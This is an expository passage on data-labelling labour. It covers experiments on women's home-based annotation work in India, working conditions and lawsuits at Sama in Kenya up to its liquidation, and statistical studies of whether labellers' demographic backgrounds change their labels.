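Everyone in the Sama trial had applied for training and could travel to an office. *Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2025) reports an experiment designed to reach people who had not applied for training and could not travel to an office. The researchers recruited women from 1,670 lower-middle-income households in and around Kolkata, in the Indian state of West Bengal. None of the women had a job or was in training, and 69 per cent had never worked for pay. Recruiters did not mention that a job offer might follow, so the sample was not limited to women already interested in work.

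A control group of women received no offer, and the rest were each offered one month's part-time work through Karya's app. The work involved reading sentences aloud or answering questions, in Hindi or Bangla, to produce speech recordings for training language software. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025), in *Learning from Job Offers*, call these jobs data annotation, though they involved no labelling. The women earned up to one rupee a task and could do up to 4,000 tasks, so the most they could earn was about $50, roughly a third of an average household's monthly income.

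The jobs differed in three ways. Some women could work from home, while others had to come to a nearby office with an all-female staff. Some could look after children while working, but others got no pay for a recording with a child's voice in it. Some could work at any time, while others had to choose a three-hour slot and could not open the app outside it.

| Work arrangement | Women who started work |
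|---|---|
| At home, any hours, children allowed | 47.9% |
| At home, fixed hours, children allowed | 45.6% |
| At home, any hours, no children | 28.6% |
| At home, fixed hours, no children | 29.2% |
| At an office, no children | 14.6% |

Working from home doubled the share of women who started, from 14.6 to 29.2 per cent, even when hours were fixed and children had to stay away. Letting women combine the work with childcare added another 16 to 19 percentage points. Letting them choose their hours made no significant difference, so they could apparently set aside a regular time to work. According to J-PAL's *Improving Female Labor Force Participation through Flexible, Internet-mediated Gig Work in India*, 208 women received the most flexible offer, so about 100 of them started. Women counted as starting if they submitted at least one task, but the pattern was similar when the researchers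 required as many as 100 tasks.

So about a third of the women would work on the most flexible terms but not in an office, and they tended to hold more traditional views. The increase in the share who started work when jobs were flexible was 50 per cent larger among women whose views on women's roles were more traditional than average than among the other women, even after adjusting for education, age, religion, young children and living with in-laws. Only 36 per cent of all the women had the final say on whether they took a job.

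Just over half of the women given the most flexible offer of work at home still remained out of work. To join the trial, women had to be able to read Hindi or Bangla and have access to a smartphone, and they were more likely to have been to school than the average woman in West Bengal. Karya says its app lets people work without having to "migrate, commute, or step outside restrictive environments". The trial supports that claim for literate women with a phone, who are a different group from the unemployed school leavers and graduates at Sama's offices.

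Asking women what work they want may be a poor way to find out. Before making any offers, the researchers described the five jobs to each woman and asked whether she would accept them. Ho reports that women outside the workforce made costly mistakes when they predicted which future jobs they would take, and that a real offer made their predictions more accurate. This pattern suggests the women learned more about what their families would accept than about their own abilities.

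### Whether home work leads to other jobs

Two to three months after the first job, the researchers made every woman a new job offer, chosen at random. Some of the new jobs were on the app again, and others involved sewing masks or making jewellery. Women whose first offer had been more flexible than their second were 5 percentage points more likely to start the second job, and the increase was 7 points among women who had never worked before. Among women offered an office job in the second round, those whose first offer had been more flexible were 8 points more likely to start than those who had received no offer in the first round.

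These effects are modest and close to the smallest that a trial of this size can detect, but they are in the direction that supporters of home work would hope for. Ho and colleagues, who call such work a gateway job, found that a job offer slightly shifted women's views on women's roles, and that the entire change occurred among women with more traditional views. Children over 12 also became a little less traditional, and children whose mothers had received an offer were 9 percentage points more likely to say that their father had helped at home. But the women had also learned that this employer paid them, which might have made its office seem safer. If so, home work for one company would do less to prepare women for a job at another.

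The experiment cannot show what happens to women who work from home for years. Each job lasted a month, and the women could not choose to stay at home instead of moving on to the office. Some might remain in part-time work that pays by the task if they had that choice.

### What home working did to speed and accuracy

Home work brings in so many more people that the researchers wanted to know why employers don't offer it more often. They unexpectedly offered the most flexible job to half of the women whose initial offer had been a less flexible one. This let them separate the effect of working at home from the kind of worker that a home job attracts.

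Women who had accepted an office job and then switched to working from home were 20 per cent slower and 4 per cent less accurate than those who stayed in the office. Their accuracy fell more on harder tasks. At home, they performed about as well as women who had been offered home work from the start, so the drop came from working at home rather than from differences between the women. Periods of uninterrupted work were 25 per cent shorter at home, and people worked faster and better when they could work for longer without interruption.

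A worker paid by the task bears most of that cost, because if a task takes 20 per cent longer for the same money, her hourly earnings fall by about 17 per cent. Lower accuracy also costs the client money if it has to pay more people to do each task. The tasks were recordings that a team of checkers scored for correctness, so the result may not apply exactly to labelling images or judging chatbot answers. It does suggest that an employer who recruits women by offering home work should expect slightly worse output because of where they work, and should not take it as a sign that they are worse workers.

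### More pay or a job at home

Jalota and Ho tested whether better pay would persuade women to work in an office. They randomly offered 3,200 married women in Mumbai, all outside the workforce, a job at home or in an office, at a low, medium or high wage. The job was labelling data for AI models through Rani Work, a platform belonging to the Myna Mahila Foundation.

Ho reports that 56 per cent of women started the home job and only 27 per cent the office job, although the offices were for women only, allowed children and were within five minutes' walk. Even a wage that would have doubled household income raised the share who started by only 8 percentage points. Husbands in a parallel experiment responded more to pay and did not care where the job was. According to the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *What works for her?* (2023), only 23 per cent of Indian women were in the labour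 force, despite a high willingness to work.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers changed the home job to require a two-minute daily visit to the office. The share of women who started it fell by a quarter, or about 14 percentage points, half the gap between the home and office jobs. The visit was too short to take much time away from housework, and women from more traditional households accounted for the drop. A social enterprise could therefore lose many such women by requiring even a short daily office visit, however much it pays.

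## Fieldwork inside social enterprises, and the closure of Sama

The Nairobi trial left open how Sama treated its staff. In April and May 2023, Muldoon and colleagues visited two Sama offices in Nairobi and one in Gulu and asked about contracts, targets and managers. They held 46 interviews of 45 to 75 minutes with staff ranging from entry-level labellers to managers in charge of hundreds of people. They also watched people at work and read some internal documents.

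Sama's senior managers had volunteered the company for the study, and they arranged most of the interviews in its meeting rooms. Some labellers said that managers had personally invited them. The researchers therefore also found current and former staff without Sama's help, including moderators who had lost their jobs and people whose contracts had lapsed during attempts to form a union. Because the interviewees found through Sama had reasons to be polite and the others had reasons to be angry, the researchers checked the two groups' accounts against each other.

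### Pay and the company's own living wage

Sama advertised that it paid at least a living wage. Its impact team calculated that wage each year using the Anker method, which is based on the local cost of a family's essentials plus a margin for emergencies. The 2022 living wage was Ksh 27,469 a month in Kenya (about $201) and 819,495 Ugandan shillings a month in Gulu (about $220). Muldoon and colleagues compared these figures with payslips and labellers' accounts of their base pay.

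| Monthly base pay | Amount | Share of Sama's living wage |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, on a payslip | Ksh 23,805 | 87% |
| Kenya, one labeller's own pay | Ksh 28,000 | 102% |
| Kenya, newcomers, according to a labeller | Ksh 20,000 | 73% |
| Uganda, lowest reported | USh 620,000 | 76% |
| Uganda, highest reported on the bottom pay scale | USh 800,000 | 98% |

A senior manager said that everyone reached the living wage with benefits and bonuses included, and partly blamed inflation for the shortfall in base pay. Inflation can explain some of the shortfall, because Sama estimated that the living wage in Kenya rose by 14.3 per cent in 2022. If Ksh 27,469 is the figure after that rise, the previous one was about Ksh 24,000, almost exactly the pay on the payslip. But inflation cannot explain a starting salary of Ksh 20,000. Another senior employee said that the company had some flexibility and liked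 to use it to pay a little less. Because the manager was counting bonuses, a labeller who misses the targets may not earn a living wage.

Sama also advertised that its workers' earnings rose 3.6-fold on average when they joined. Earnings in the trial's control group rose as much over two and a half years without Sama, so the figure does not measure what the company added. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) revisits Samasource's older claim that its workers' incomes had quadrupled after four years, which has the same flaw.

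### Short contracts and the bench

Most of the labellers had contracts for one or three months, and some for a single week, though senior managers told the researchers that most staff probably had yearly contracts. One person, interviewed on a Friday, had no contract for the following week and did not want to think about what would happen to the relatives who depended on the money.

Labellers on Sama's unpaid bench sometimes waited months for another project. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* reports that other Kenyan outsourcing companies use the same system, and that being on call effectively stops people from looking for other work. A senior employee joined Sama believing that it offered full-time jobs as an alternative to gig work, and was surprised by the short contracts.

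The bench also put pressure on people who still had work. They told Muldoon and colleagues that co-workers skipped lunch and stayed late to avoid being cut next. Managers hardly needed to make the threat explicit, because so many former workers were already waiting for a project.

### Unpaid hours

Labellers worked from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., five days a week, with an hour of breaks each day. Many also spent one or two hours travelling each way. Software classed their time as productive, idle or, if they had opened a different website, out of focus. One labeller said that toilet visits counted towards the hour of breaks, so people learned to delay going.

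Team leaders could make labellers who missed the day's target stay for an extra hour without pay. If they missed it all week, the company could ask them to work an unpaid shift of five or six hours on Saturday. In such a week, a labeller would work at least 55 hours for 45 hours' pay, which cuts the hourly rate by at least 18 per cent. Those who still fell short could lose their jobs within six weeks. The interviews do not show how common such weeks were, but several people described constant tiredness and a fear of complaining.

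### Pregnancy, favours and the power to renew

Sama promised equal pay for men and women, and Muldoon and colleagues heard of no differences in pay. It also promised new parents three months' leave, but some managers avoided paying for it by putting women on the bench shortly before their babies were due. One worker said this had happened to five, six or seven friends.

The male managers who asked women for sex in return for jobs also had power over the women they had already hired. Interviewees at more than one office described relationships between managers and junior staff as widespread, and said that women saw them as the only way to keep their jobs. One woman reportedly won three promotions in six months because a manager favoured her. These are individual accounts and can't be used to calculate a rate, but the short contracts make them easier to believe, because a manager who decides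 every month whether to renew someone's contract can punish a refusal without dismissing anyone.

### What workers valued

Many interviewees were nevertheless grateful for the work. Their wages had paid for courses and small assets, cleared debts and supported parents and siblings. Muldoon and colleagues describe the job as life-changing for people who managed to stay for several years. One worker who had lived on the street for two years was glad to have the job but would have left at once for something better. Others found the pay too low to live on. One had borrowed 300,000 Ugandan shillings (about $81) and said the whole month's salary went on repaying loans.

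People who had worked for other outsourcing companies in the region thought Sama was among the better employers. One senior manager estimated that it paid 10 to 15 per cent above the going rate. The researchers did not collect systematic evidence from Sama's competitors, so the comparison is based on these impressions.

The fieldwork is consistent with the trial. The trial by Atkin and colleagues compared Sama's recruits with similar people who had to find other work in Nairobi, while Muldoon and colleagues compared Sama with its own promises and with a standard of decent work. A job can be better than the alternatives and still be insecure and exhausting. But the trial makes it harder to dismiss the workers' gratitude as politeness towards researchers whom the company had invited.

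Labellers were less sure that the job would lead to a better one. Sama called itself a bridge to formal employment, but it had recently placed few people in better jobs and had not surveyed its former staff for some time. Several labellers said their labelling skills were useful only at other labelling companies, though many valued what they had learned about communication and office work.

### How the score rose from 0 to 5

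The visits were part of a Fairwork audit, which scored Sama 0 out of 10 in August 2023 and 5 by December. In between, Sama had raised all entry-level wages to at least the living wage, not counting bonuses, made 12-month contracts standard, set up systems to prevent unpaid overtime and stopped using screen-monitoring software. Some of the original interviewees confirmed the changes in follow-up conversations. Fairwork has an interest in showing that its audits work, but these interviewees had little reason to invent improvements.

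Some of the rise may reflect better paperwork, but the higher wages and longer contracts were real costs that Appen avoided in Imus. The longer contracts did not end the bench, which Fairwork still found in 2025.

### Humans in the Loop and the problem of distance

Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise, offers refugees work labelling data and doing live monitoring of AI systems. It contracts workers directly in Bulgaria. Elsewhere, mostly in Western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, it passes orders to charities and small companies, which engage the workers.

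*Who Powers AI?* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) reports on an audit of Humans in the Loop for Fairwork. When the audit began in 2024, the company had no sufficiently reliable way to check that its partners gave workers the conditions its policies required. This created additional difficulties for subcontracted workers, especially those living in crisis zones. Sama's own managers broke its promises, and it could discipline them, whereas Humans in the Loop first had to find out what was happening inside other organisations, some of them working amid a conflict.

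It introduced the auditors to its partners, made 14 changes and scored 6 out of 10. Appen's office in Imus, which has no social mission, scored 4. The social enterprises did slightly better, but the audits covered only three companies, all of which agreed to take part, so they can't show that social enterprises in general treat people better. Working through partners also has a benefit the score doesn't measure, since a local charity can reach refugees whom a company in Bulgaria could never hire directly.

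### Whether price competition erodes a social mission

Muldoon and colleagues blame competition for much of what they found. Clients can move a labelling order to the other side of the world for a small saving, and surveys suggest that they care more about cost and quality than about how labellers are treated. A company that offers longer contracts, higher wages or paid leave must either charge more and risk losing orders, or accept a smaller profit. One Sama employee said the social mission won over some customers but could put others off, and the company worried that clients would take it as a sign of poor quality.

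Investors add to the pressure. Sama began as a non-profit, became a for-profit company and raised $14.8 million and then $70 million. Late-stage investors typically aim for a return of at least 20 per cent a year and hold their shares for about six years:

$$1.20^6 \approx 2.99$$

On those terms, the $70 million would have to grow to about $209 million. Muldoon and colleagues argue that returns like these are very likely to conflict with social aims.

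The structure of the market partly supports the argument. Alyanak and colleagues found 116 outsourcing companies that do labelling or content moderation, at least 86 of them founded since 2010. Only 19 described themselves as practising impact sourcing or ethical outsourcing, so social enterprises compete mostly with companies that make no such claim. But the paper also cites estimates that the data collection and labelling market grew by about 70 per cent in two years, from $2.22 billion in 2022 to $3.77 billion in 2024, which should leave sellers some room on price.

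Sama's improvements count against the strong version of the argument. It found the money for a living wage and year-long contracts within months, while its competitors stayed the same. The labeller with the payslip needed a 15 per cent rise to reach the living wage. If base pay made up half of what Sama charged, passing on the whole cost would have raised its prices by about 8 per cent. Sama might have lost some orders, but competition had evidently not made the rise impossible.

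Muldoon and colleagues accept this and conclude that a company is also under pressure from the law, bad publicity and its own staff, and that conditions decline when these pressures are weak. This fits the timing of the changes at Sama, which came after the researchers had presented their results, in a year when moderators were suing the company and the press was following the case. But this version is harder to test, since almost any change in conditions could be attributed to one pressure or the other.

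Patient investors had less effect than one might hope. The $70 million round included a development fund and a pension fund, and managers said that both would accept lower margins and wait longer for returns. If they accepted 10 per cent a year, for instance, the investment would need to grow to only $124 million in six years. But in 2023, two years after the investment, Sama was still paying some labellers less than its own living wage and leaving others without project work. The investment probably made the improvements easier to afford, but it did not prompt them.

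Low pay was also partly a matter of principle. Leila Janah, Sama's founder, defended pay levels in the region by arguing that paying people substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which follows complaints against companies. Muldoon and colleagues make a strong case that conditions were poor. Their case that competition had made them worse is weaker, because they offer no prices, lost bids or financial accounts, and no comparable evidence on conditions when Sama was a non-profit.

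### The moderators' lawsuits

Sama started labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office was also moderating Facebook posts from all over Africa, according to the technology news site Tech-ish. Moderators brought the lawsuits that followed, but the cases matter to labellers because both groups worked for Sama and, in the end, depended on Meta as a client.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. His supporters' press statement, which the Kenyan policy network KICTANet (2022) circulated, lists unpaid overtime, unlawful deductions and wrongful dismissal among his claims. He also alleges that misleading job advertisements hid what the work involved, which he calls forced labour, and that Sama brought disadvantaged recruits from other African countries under false pretences, which he calls trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate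 and disappointing". The allegations matter for impact sourcing because the people it aims to hire are also those least able to turn down a job once they learn what it involves.

In March 2023 another 43 moderators sued. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, summarise their argument that Meta was responsible for their working conditions because it benefited from the work and controlled parts of it. The group grew to 184. Its members say that Sama dismissed them for organising a union and that Majorel, which took over the moderation, then refused to consider them.

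That June the employment court ruled that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer, according to DW's *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*. The two sides then tried mediation, which had failed by October 2023 (Obulutsa, Ross and Potter, 2023, *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says*). Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company based elsewhere. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024, allowing both cases to go to trial, according to the legal website Conflict of Laws. In February 2026 the employment court postponed a ruling in the larger case, delaying the trial again.

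The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that 35 technology workers petitioned against a bill before parliament. The workers say in the petition that Kenya's president announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a later suit against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company, seeking Sh120 million for each claimant.

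### The end of Meta's contract

More than 250 moderators lost their jobs when Sama stopped moderating content in 2023. Sama then concentrated on labelling and kept Meta as a client. Early in 2026, two Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that labellers in Nairobi were watching private recordings from Meta's smart glasses. The recordings showed bathroom visits, bank cards and pornography, according to the Kenyan news site HapaKenya (2026). The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, adds that some people did not know they were being filmed and that filters had left some faces visible.

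After lawsuits and regulators' inquiries, Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. On 16 April 2026 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. According to AI Directory, Meta said Sama had not met its standards. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Annepeace Alwala, speaking for Sama in TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026), said that changes in clients' programmes were standard in the industry and that staff had living wages, medical cover and counselling. The labour rights group Equidem, in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, accuses Meta of walking away instead of correcting the harm.

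The recordings came from Meta's product, so Sama cannot have been responsible for what was in them, though it could have handled them badly. Either way, the labellers who had reported what they saw were among the people most likely to lose their jobs. Others in the industry may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

### What dependence on one client did

Sama had between 2,000 and 4,000 employees in East Africa at any one time in 2023. If that was still true in 2026, the end of its contract with Meta removed between 28 and 55 per cent of those jobs. *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* (Nzomo, 2026) describes the Meta work as central to Sama's operations in Kenya. Sama's clients also included General Motors, Ford, Microsoft and Google, but having many clients does not spread the risk if one of them supplies so much of the work.

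Sama's social mission may have encouraged it to rely on very large orders. A senior employee told Muldoon and colleagues that Sama could gauge its impact by counting the people it hired, since it recruited from disadvantaged groups. By that measure, one enormous order is better than several small ones, because the risk of losing all the work at once is not counted.

Dependence on one client also weakened the gains from the 2023 audit. A living wage and a 12-month contract do little for someone whose job disappears, and none of Fairwork's five principles covers how much of a company's work comes from one client. Vota makes a similar complaint about the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment. He says it checked the fire exits, but nobody checked what would happen if the client left.

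Sama's labellers then competed with one another for other work. In the trial, former Sama workers earned more than the control group, but they had left a few at a time. The same experience probably helps less when 1,108 people with similar CVs look for jobs in one city in the same month.

### Liquidation

In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, Perrigo (2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. He cited a letter to creditors in which the company blamed lawsuits.

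The loss of the Meta contract was probably the immediate cause of Sama's closure. Sama closed less than seven months after announcing that Meta had left, whereas it had kept operating for four and a half years after Motaung sued. Legal costs must still have hurt, and new claims were arriving in 2026. The lawsuits may well have already weakened the company and made Meta harder to replace, since a new client would have had to consider the publicity and the possibility that a Kenyan court would treat it as an employer too.

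Price seems to have played little part in Sama's closure. Meta gave standards as its reason for leaving, and no account mentions a cheaper competitor. Muldoon and colleagues were right that clients hold most of the power in this market, but Sama closed because one client decided to stop buying.

The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns on technology companies, sees the layoffs of 2023 and 2026 as a pattern. It estimates that they affected nearly 2,000 Kenyan workers (HapaKenya, 2026). The two rounds total only about 1,360, so the estimate must include people who lost work in other ways. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the group called in November for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. More than 100 former workers were seeking redress that month, according to *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of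 digital labour* (Nabiswa). A company in liquidation may have little left to pay them with, so whether they get redress now depends largely on whether the courts hold Meta responsible.

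## Experiments on whether labellers' backgrounds change labels and models

Crowd platforms, outsourcing companies and social enterprises hire rather different people. This matters to a model's users only if different labellers give different answers and the model learns something different as a result. Researchers have compared labels far more often than the models trained on them. Most have recruited Americans online and grouped them by race, sex, age or politics. Social enterprises select people mainly by income, so the results are only indirect evidence about impact sourcing.

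### Many people judging the same items

In the standard design, many labellers of known background judge the same items, and researchers compare the groups' answers. If the groups judged different items, a gap between their answers might come from the items instead. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reports a case of this in an existing collection of hate-speech labels. Hindu labellers seemed unusually lenient towards posts full of slang and misspellings. But more Hindu labellers happened to receive such posts, and they tended to rate them as not hateful, so the apparent leniency may have been unrelated to religion.

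Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, avoided this problem by having every labeller judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White people in each of three age groups. Labellers answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a judgement that the conversation was unsafe. The researchers removed 19 people who had rushed or given the same answer throughout, which left 104 judgements per conversation, compared with three to five in most labelling projects.

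Google's own safety experts also labelled these conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34 per cent of them, so a model that copied the experts perfectly would be wrong about a third of the time by the crowd's standard. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30 per cent of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent. Majority voting probably explains part of this imbalance. Individual labellers judged conversations unsafe about a third of the time, but a conversation that 40 of the 104 labellers call unsafe still gets the majority label "safe".

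Even this design gives only a rough estimate of what a group thinks about any one conversation. The final pool had 23 Black labellers, and if half of them called a conversation unsafe, the margin of error on that share would be about 20 percentage points. Averages across all 350 conversations are more precise. Aroyo and colleagues concluded from them that some characteristics affect judgements of safety more than others, and that labellers in a diverse pool disagree much more than usual.

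### Race, sex and attitudes in the early studies

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five contained swearing, and five were harmless and written in African American English, a family of dialects common among Black Americans. The labellers then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

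Black labellers rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than White labellers did, at 3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, the less offensive they found these posts, with a correlation of −0.51. Squaring the correlation shows that beliefs were associated with about 26 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings, compared with about 1 per cent for the difference between Black and White labellers. People answered the questions about racism just after rating racist posts, so their ratings may have influenced their answers, which would exaggerate the link.

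In a second experiment, closer to ordinary labelling, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black labellers for each post. Labellers with more racist beliefs still gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but race, sex and politics no longer made a significant difference to those ratings. Conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Black and White labellers did not differ in how offensive they found the dialect in either experiment, though the researchers had expected them to.

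*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset with a broader sample of labellers. Its 1,484 labellers matched the American population in sex, age and race, and gave 45,000 answers on four language tasks. In one task, 262 labellers rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black labellers gave ratings about 0.29 points higher than White labellers, close to the 0.26-point difference that Sap and colleagues had found. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings about 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between levels of education.

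Pei and Jurgens also compared their labels with earlier labellers' scores for the same comments. White labellers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the earlier scores, while Black and Asian labellers' averages had correlations of only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the earlier labellers were probably White. However, a representative American sample has far more White people than Black or Asian people, so the White average for each comment is based on more answers and is less noisy, which by itself would raise its correlation with the earlier scores.

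Scores also differed by background on a fairly objective task, in which labellers had to highlight the answer to a question in a passage. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with postgraduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school. People with an ordinary college degree scored 0.03 higher, which was not quite significant. The managers at Sama who preferred graduates may have been right that graduates would do better, but the gain looks small. Scores differed by race too, and Pei and Jurgens note that these gaps mirror unequal access to education in the United States. They examined 50 cases where labellers' answers did not fully match the official ones, and judged that in eight the labellers were right and the official answer was wrong.

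Biester, Sharma and colleagues found little difference between men's and women's labels in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*. They compared answers in four existing datasets, covering emotion in headlines, similarity between words, sentiment, and whether a writer is committed to a claim. They then randomly reshuffled the labels "man" and "woman" among the labellers up to 10,000 times to see how often an equally large gap appeared by chance. Only one of the 11 comparisons showed a statistically significant gap. In the sentiment task, men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often, while women preferred neutral or very strong answers.

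The headline data came from only three men and three women, so that comparison could have detected only a very large difference. The word-similarity test is more persuasive because its designers included word pairs that men and women were known to associate differently. Biester and colleagues point out that studies reporting large gaps usually concern racism or abuse, where some labellers belong to the group under attack. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) tested this directly by comparing separately hired pools of African American labellers, LGBTQ labellers and people who were neither. According to Aroyo and colleagues, the first two pools' ratings differed significantly from the third's.

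Yet members of a group do not always label content about that group differently from other people. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed labels on whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist, and found that women were no more likely than men to judge a tweet sexist.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

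A statistical model can measure how much of the variation in answers comes from the item, the labeller's group, the individual labeller and noise. In its simplest form:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + g_{k(j)} + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the answer that labeller $j$ gives to item $i$, and $\mu$ is the average answer. The term $a_i$ is how far the item departs from the average, so it is high for a vicious insult. The term $g_{k(j)}$ is how far the labeller's group departs from the average, and $b_j$ is how far the labeller departs from their own group. Everything else goes into $e_{ij}$, including careless clicks and one person's particular reaction to one item. If these terms are independent, their variances add up:

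$$\sigma^2_{total} = \sigma^2_{item} + \sigma^2_{group} + \sigma^2_{labeller} + \sigma^2_{noise}$$

Mohammadi and colleagues fitted a model of this type to the sexism labels and estimated a variance of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for labellers and 0.30 for the language of the tweet. Because the labels were yes-or-no answers, the model fixes the noise variance at about 3.29. Tweets therefore account for 79 per cent of the total variance, stable differences between labellers for 13 per cent, language for 1 per cent and noise for 8 per cent.

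In their summary, Mohammadi and colleagues attribute 8 per cent of the variation to demographics. That figure appears to be a mistake. They reach it by subtracting from 100 a figure of 92.3 per cent, which is exactly the combined share of tweets, labellers and language:

$$\frac{33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30}{33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29} \approx 0.923$$

The remainder is the fixed noise, and the calculation does not include the group differences. Their real share of the variation is likely to be smaller. The largest gap in the model was between labellers living in Africa and those living in Europe. Even if half the labellers had lived on each continent, this gap would have accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation.

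*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a similar model to errors on a task in which labellers decide whether one statement follows from another. Texts accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation attributed to specific sources, labellers for 13 per cent and individual trials for 7 per cent. These shares depend partly on what counts as an error. They assume that each text has one correct label, the consensus. When the researchers instead measured error against what each labeller personally considered correct, differences between texts almost vanished and differences between labellers became large.

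### Why a real difference can explain so little

Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another would call a comment offensive, and half the labellers come from each group. The gap is real, and with enough labellers a researcher could be certain of it. But knowing a person's group barely helps to predict their answer. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is $p(1-p)$, here 0.25, and the part due to the groups is the square of half the gap:

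$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.25} = 0.01$$

Group membership accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in answers to this comment. If 80 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other called it offensive, group membership would still account for only a quarter, because people within each group would also disagree. The share is smaller across a whole dataset, where most of the variation comes from differences between mild and vicious comments.

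*MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined about 39,000 ratings of speech recordings, many of them computer-generated, on a scale from 1 to 5. Men gave an average rating of 2.99 and women 2.89. The paper reports a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁵ that a gap this large would arise by chance. This overstates the evidence, because the test treats every rating as independent although each listener gave many. The gap is also small compared with the variation in individual ratings, which was typically about 1.2 points. The difference between men and women accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of that variation.

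Labellers' backgrounds can matter for particular items even when they explain only a small share of the variation overall. The gap between men's and women's ratings was 0.17 for the worst recordings and 0.03 for the best, so averaging over all recordings hides where people differ. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. If women rate insults aimed at women half a point higher than men do, and men rate insults aimed at men half a point higher than women do, the two groups can have the same overall average. To detect this, a researcher has to add terms to the statistical model for how each group reacts to each type of item.

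Votes are also close in borderline cases, so small differences in attitude can change the outcome. In the model of Mohammadi and colleagues, an African labeller's odds of calling a tweet sexist are 0.06 times those of a similar European. If the European is equally likely to say yes or no, the African's chance of saying yes is therefore about 5 per cent. The difference in probability would be much smaller for a tweet that nearly all Europeans find harmless or nearly all find sexist. This gap may partly reflect language. Only 24 per cent of the people who labelled the English tweets lived in English-speaking countries, and some may have missed an idiom rather than disagreed about sexism.

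### Which differences reappear

Maurer and colleagues looked for links between labellers' backgrounds and their answers in four large collections of labels on abusive language. In one of these, POPQUORN, they found none of the effects of age and race that Pei and Jurgens had reported. One likely reason is that their statistical model included a term for each labeller, which Pei and Jurgens had left out.

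Each of the 262 people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN judged about 50 comments. If one older labeller is harsh by temperament, a model without a labeller term treats those 50 harsh ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence that older people are harsh. Suppose that, once differences between comments are set aside, a fifth of the remaining variation comes from stable differences between people. The true margin of error for a comparison between groups is then wider than the model reports by a factor of

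$$\sqrt{1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.2} \approx 3.3$$

With margins that wide, the gap Pei and Jurgens found between people aged 60 to 64 and those aged 18 to 25 would no longer be statistically significant, though larger gaps, such as the 0.59 points between Black and Hispanic labellers, might still be. The figure of a fifth is an assumption, but it is not far from the 13 per cent of total variation that Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to individual labellers. Maurer and colleagues also used a method that shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so they may have missed some real ones. Their result does not show that Black and White labellers respond identically. Sap and colleagues, who averaged each person's ratings before comparing groups, found a similar gap between them.

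Effects that depended on both the labeller and the content held up better under this stricter analysis. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older labellers' ratings more than younger labellers' ratings. In another dataset, the effect of age depended on politics. Older people gave lower hatefulness ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ones among strong liberals. An analysis of age alone would have averaged out these opposite patterns.

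The dataset with the most answers per item had labellers in several parts of the world, including Egypt and China. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided its labellers into two equal groups with similar backgrounds who had judged the same comments, and ran the analysis on each group. About half of the effects appeared in both groups. For example, people who cared strongly about protecting the vulnerable gave different ratings from people who did not. Other effects appeared in only one group, including a difference in how Egyptians reacted to abusive words. A finding from one sample of Egyptian labellers, even one of ordinary size, may therefore not hold for another.

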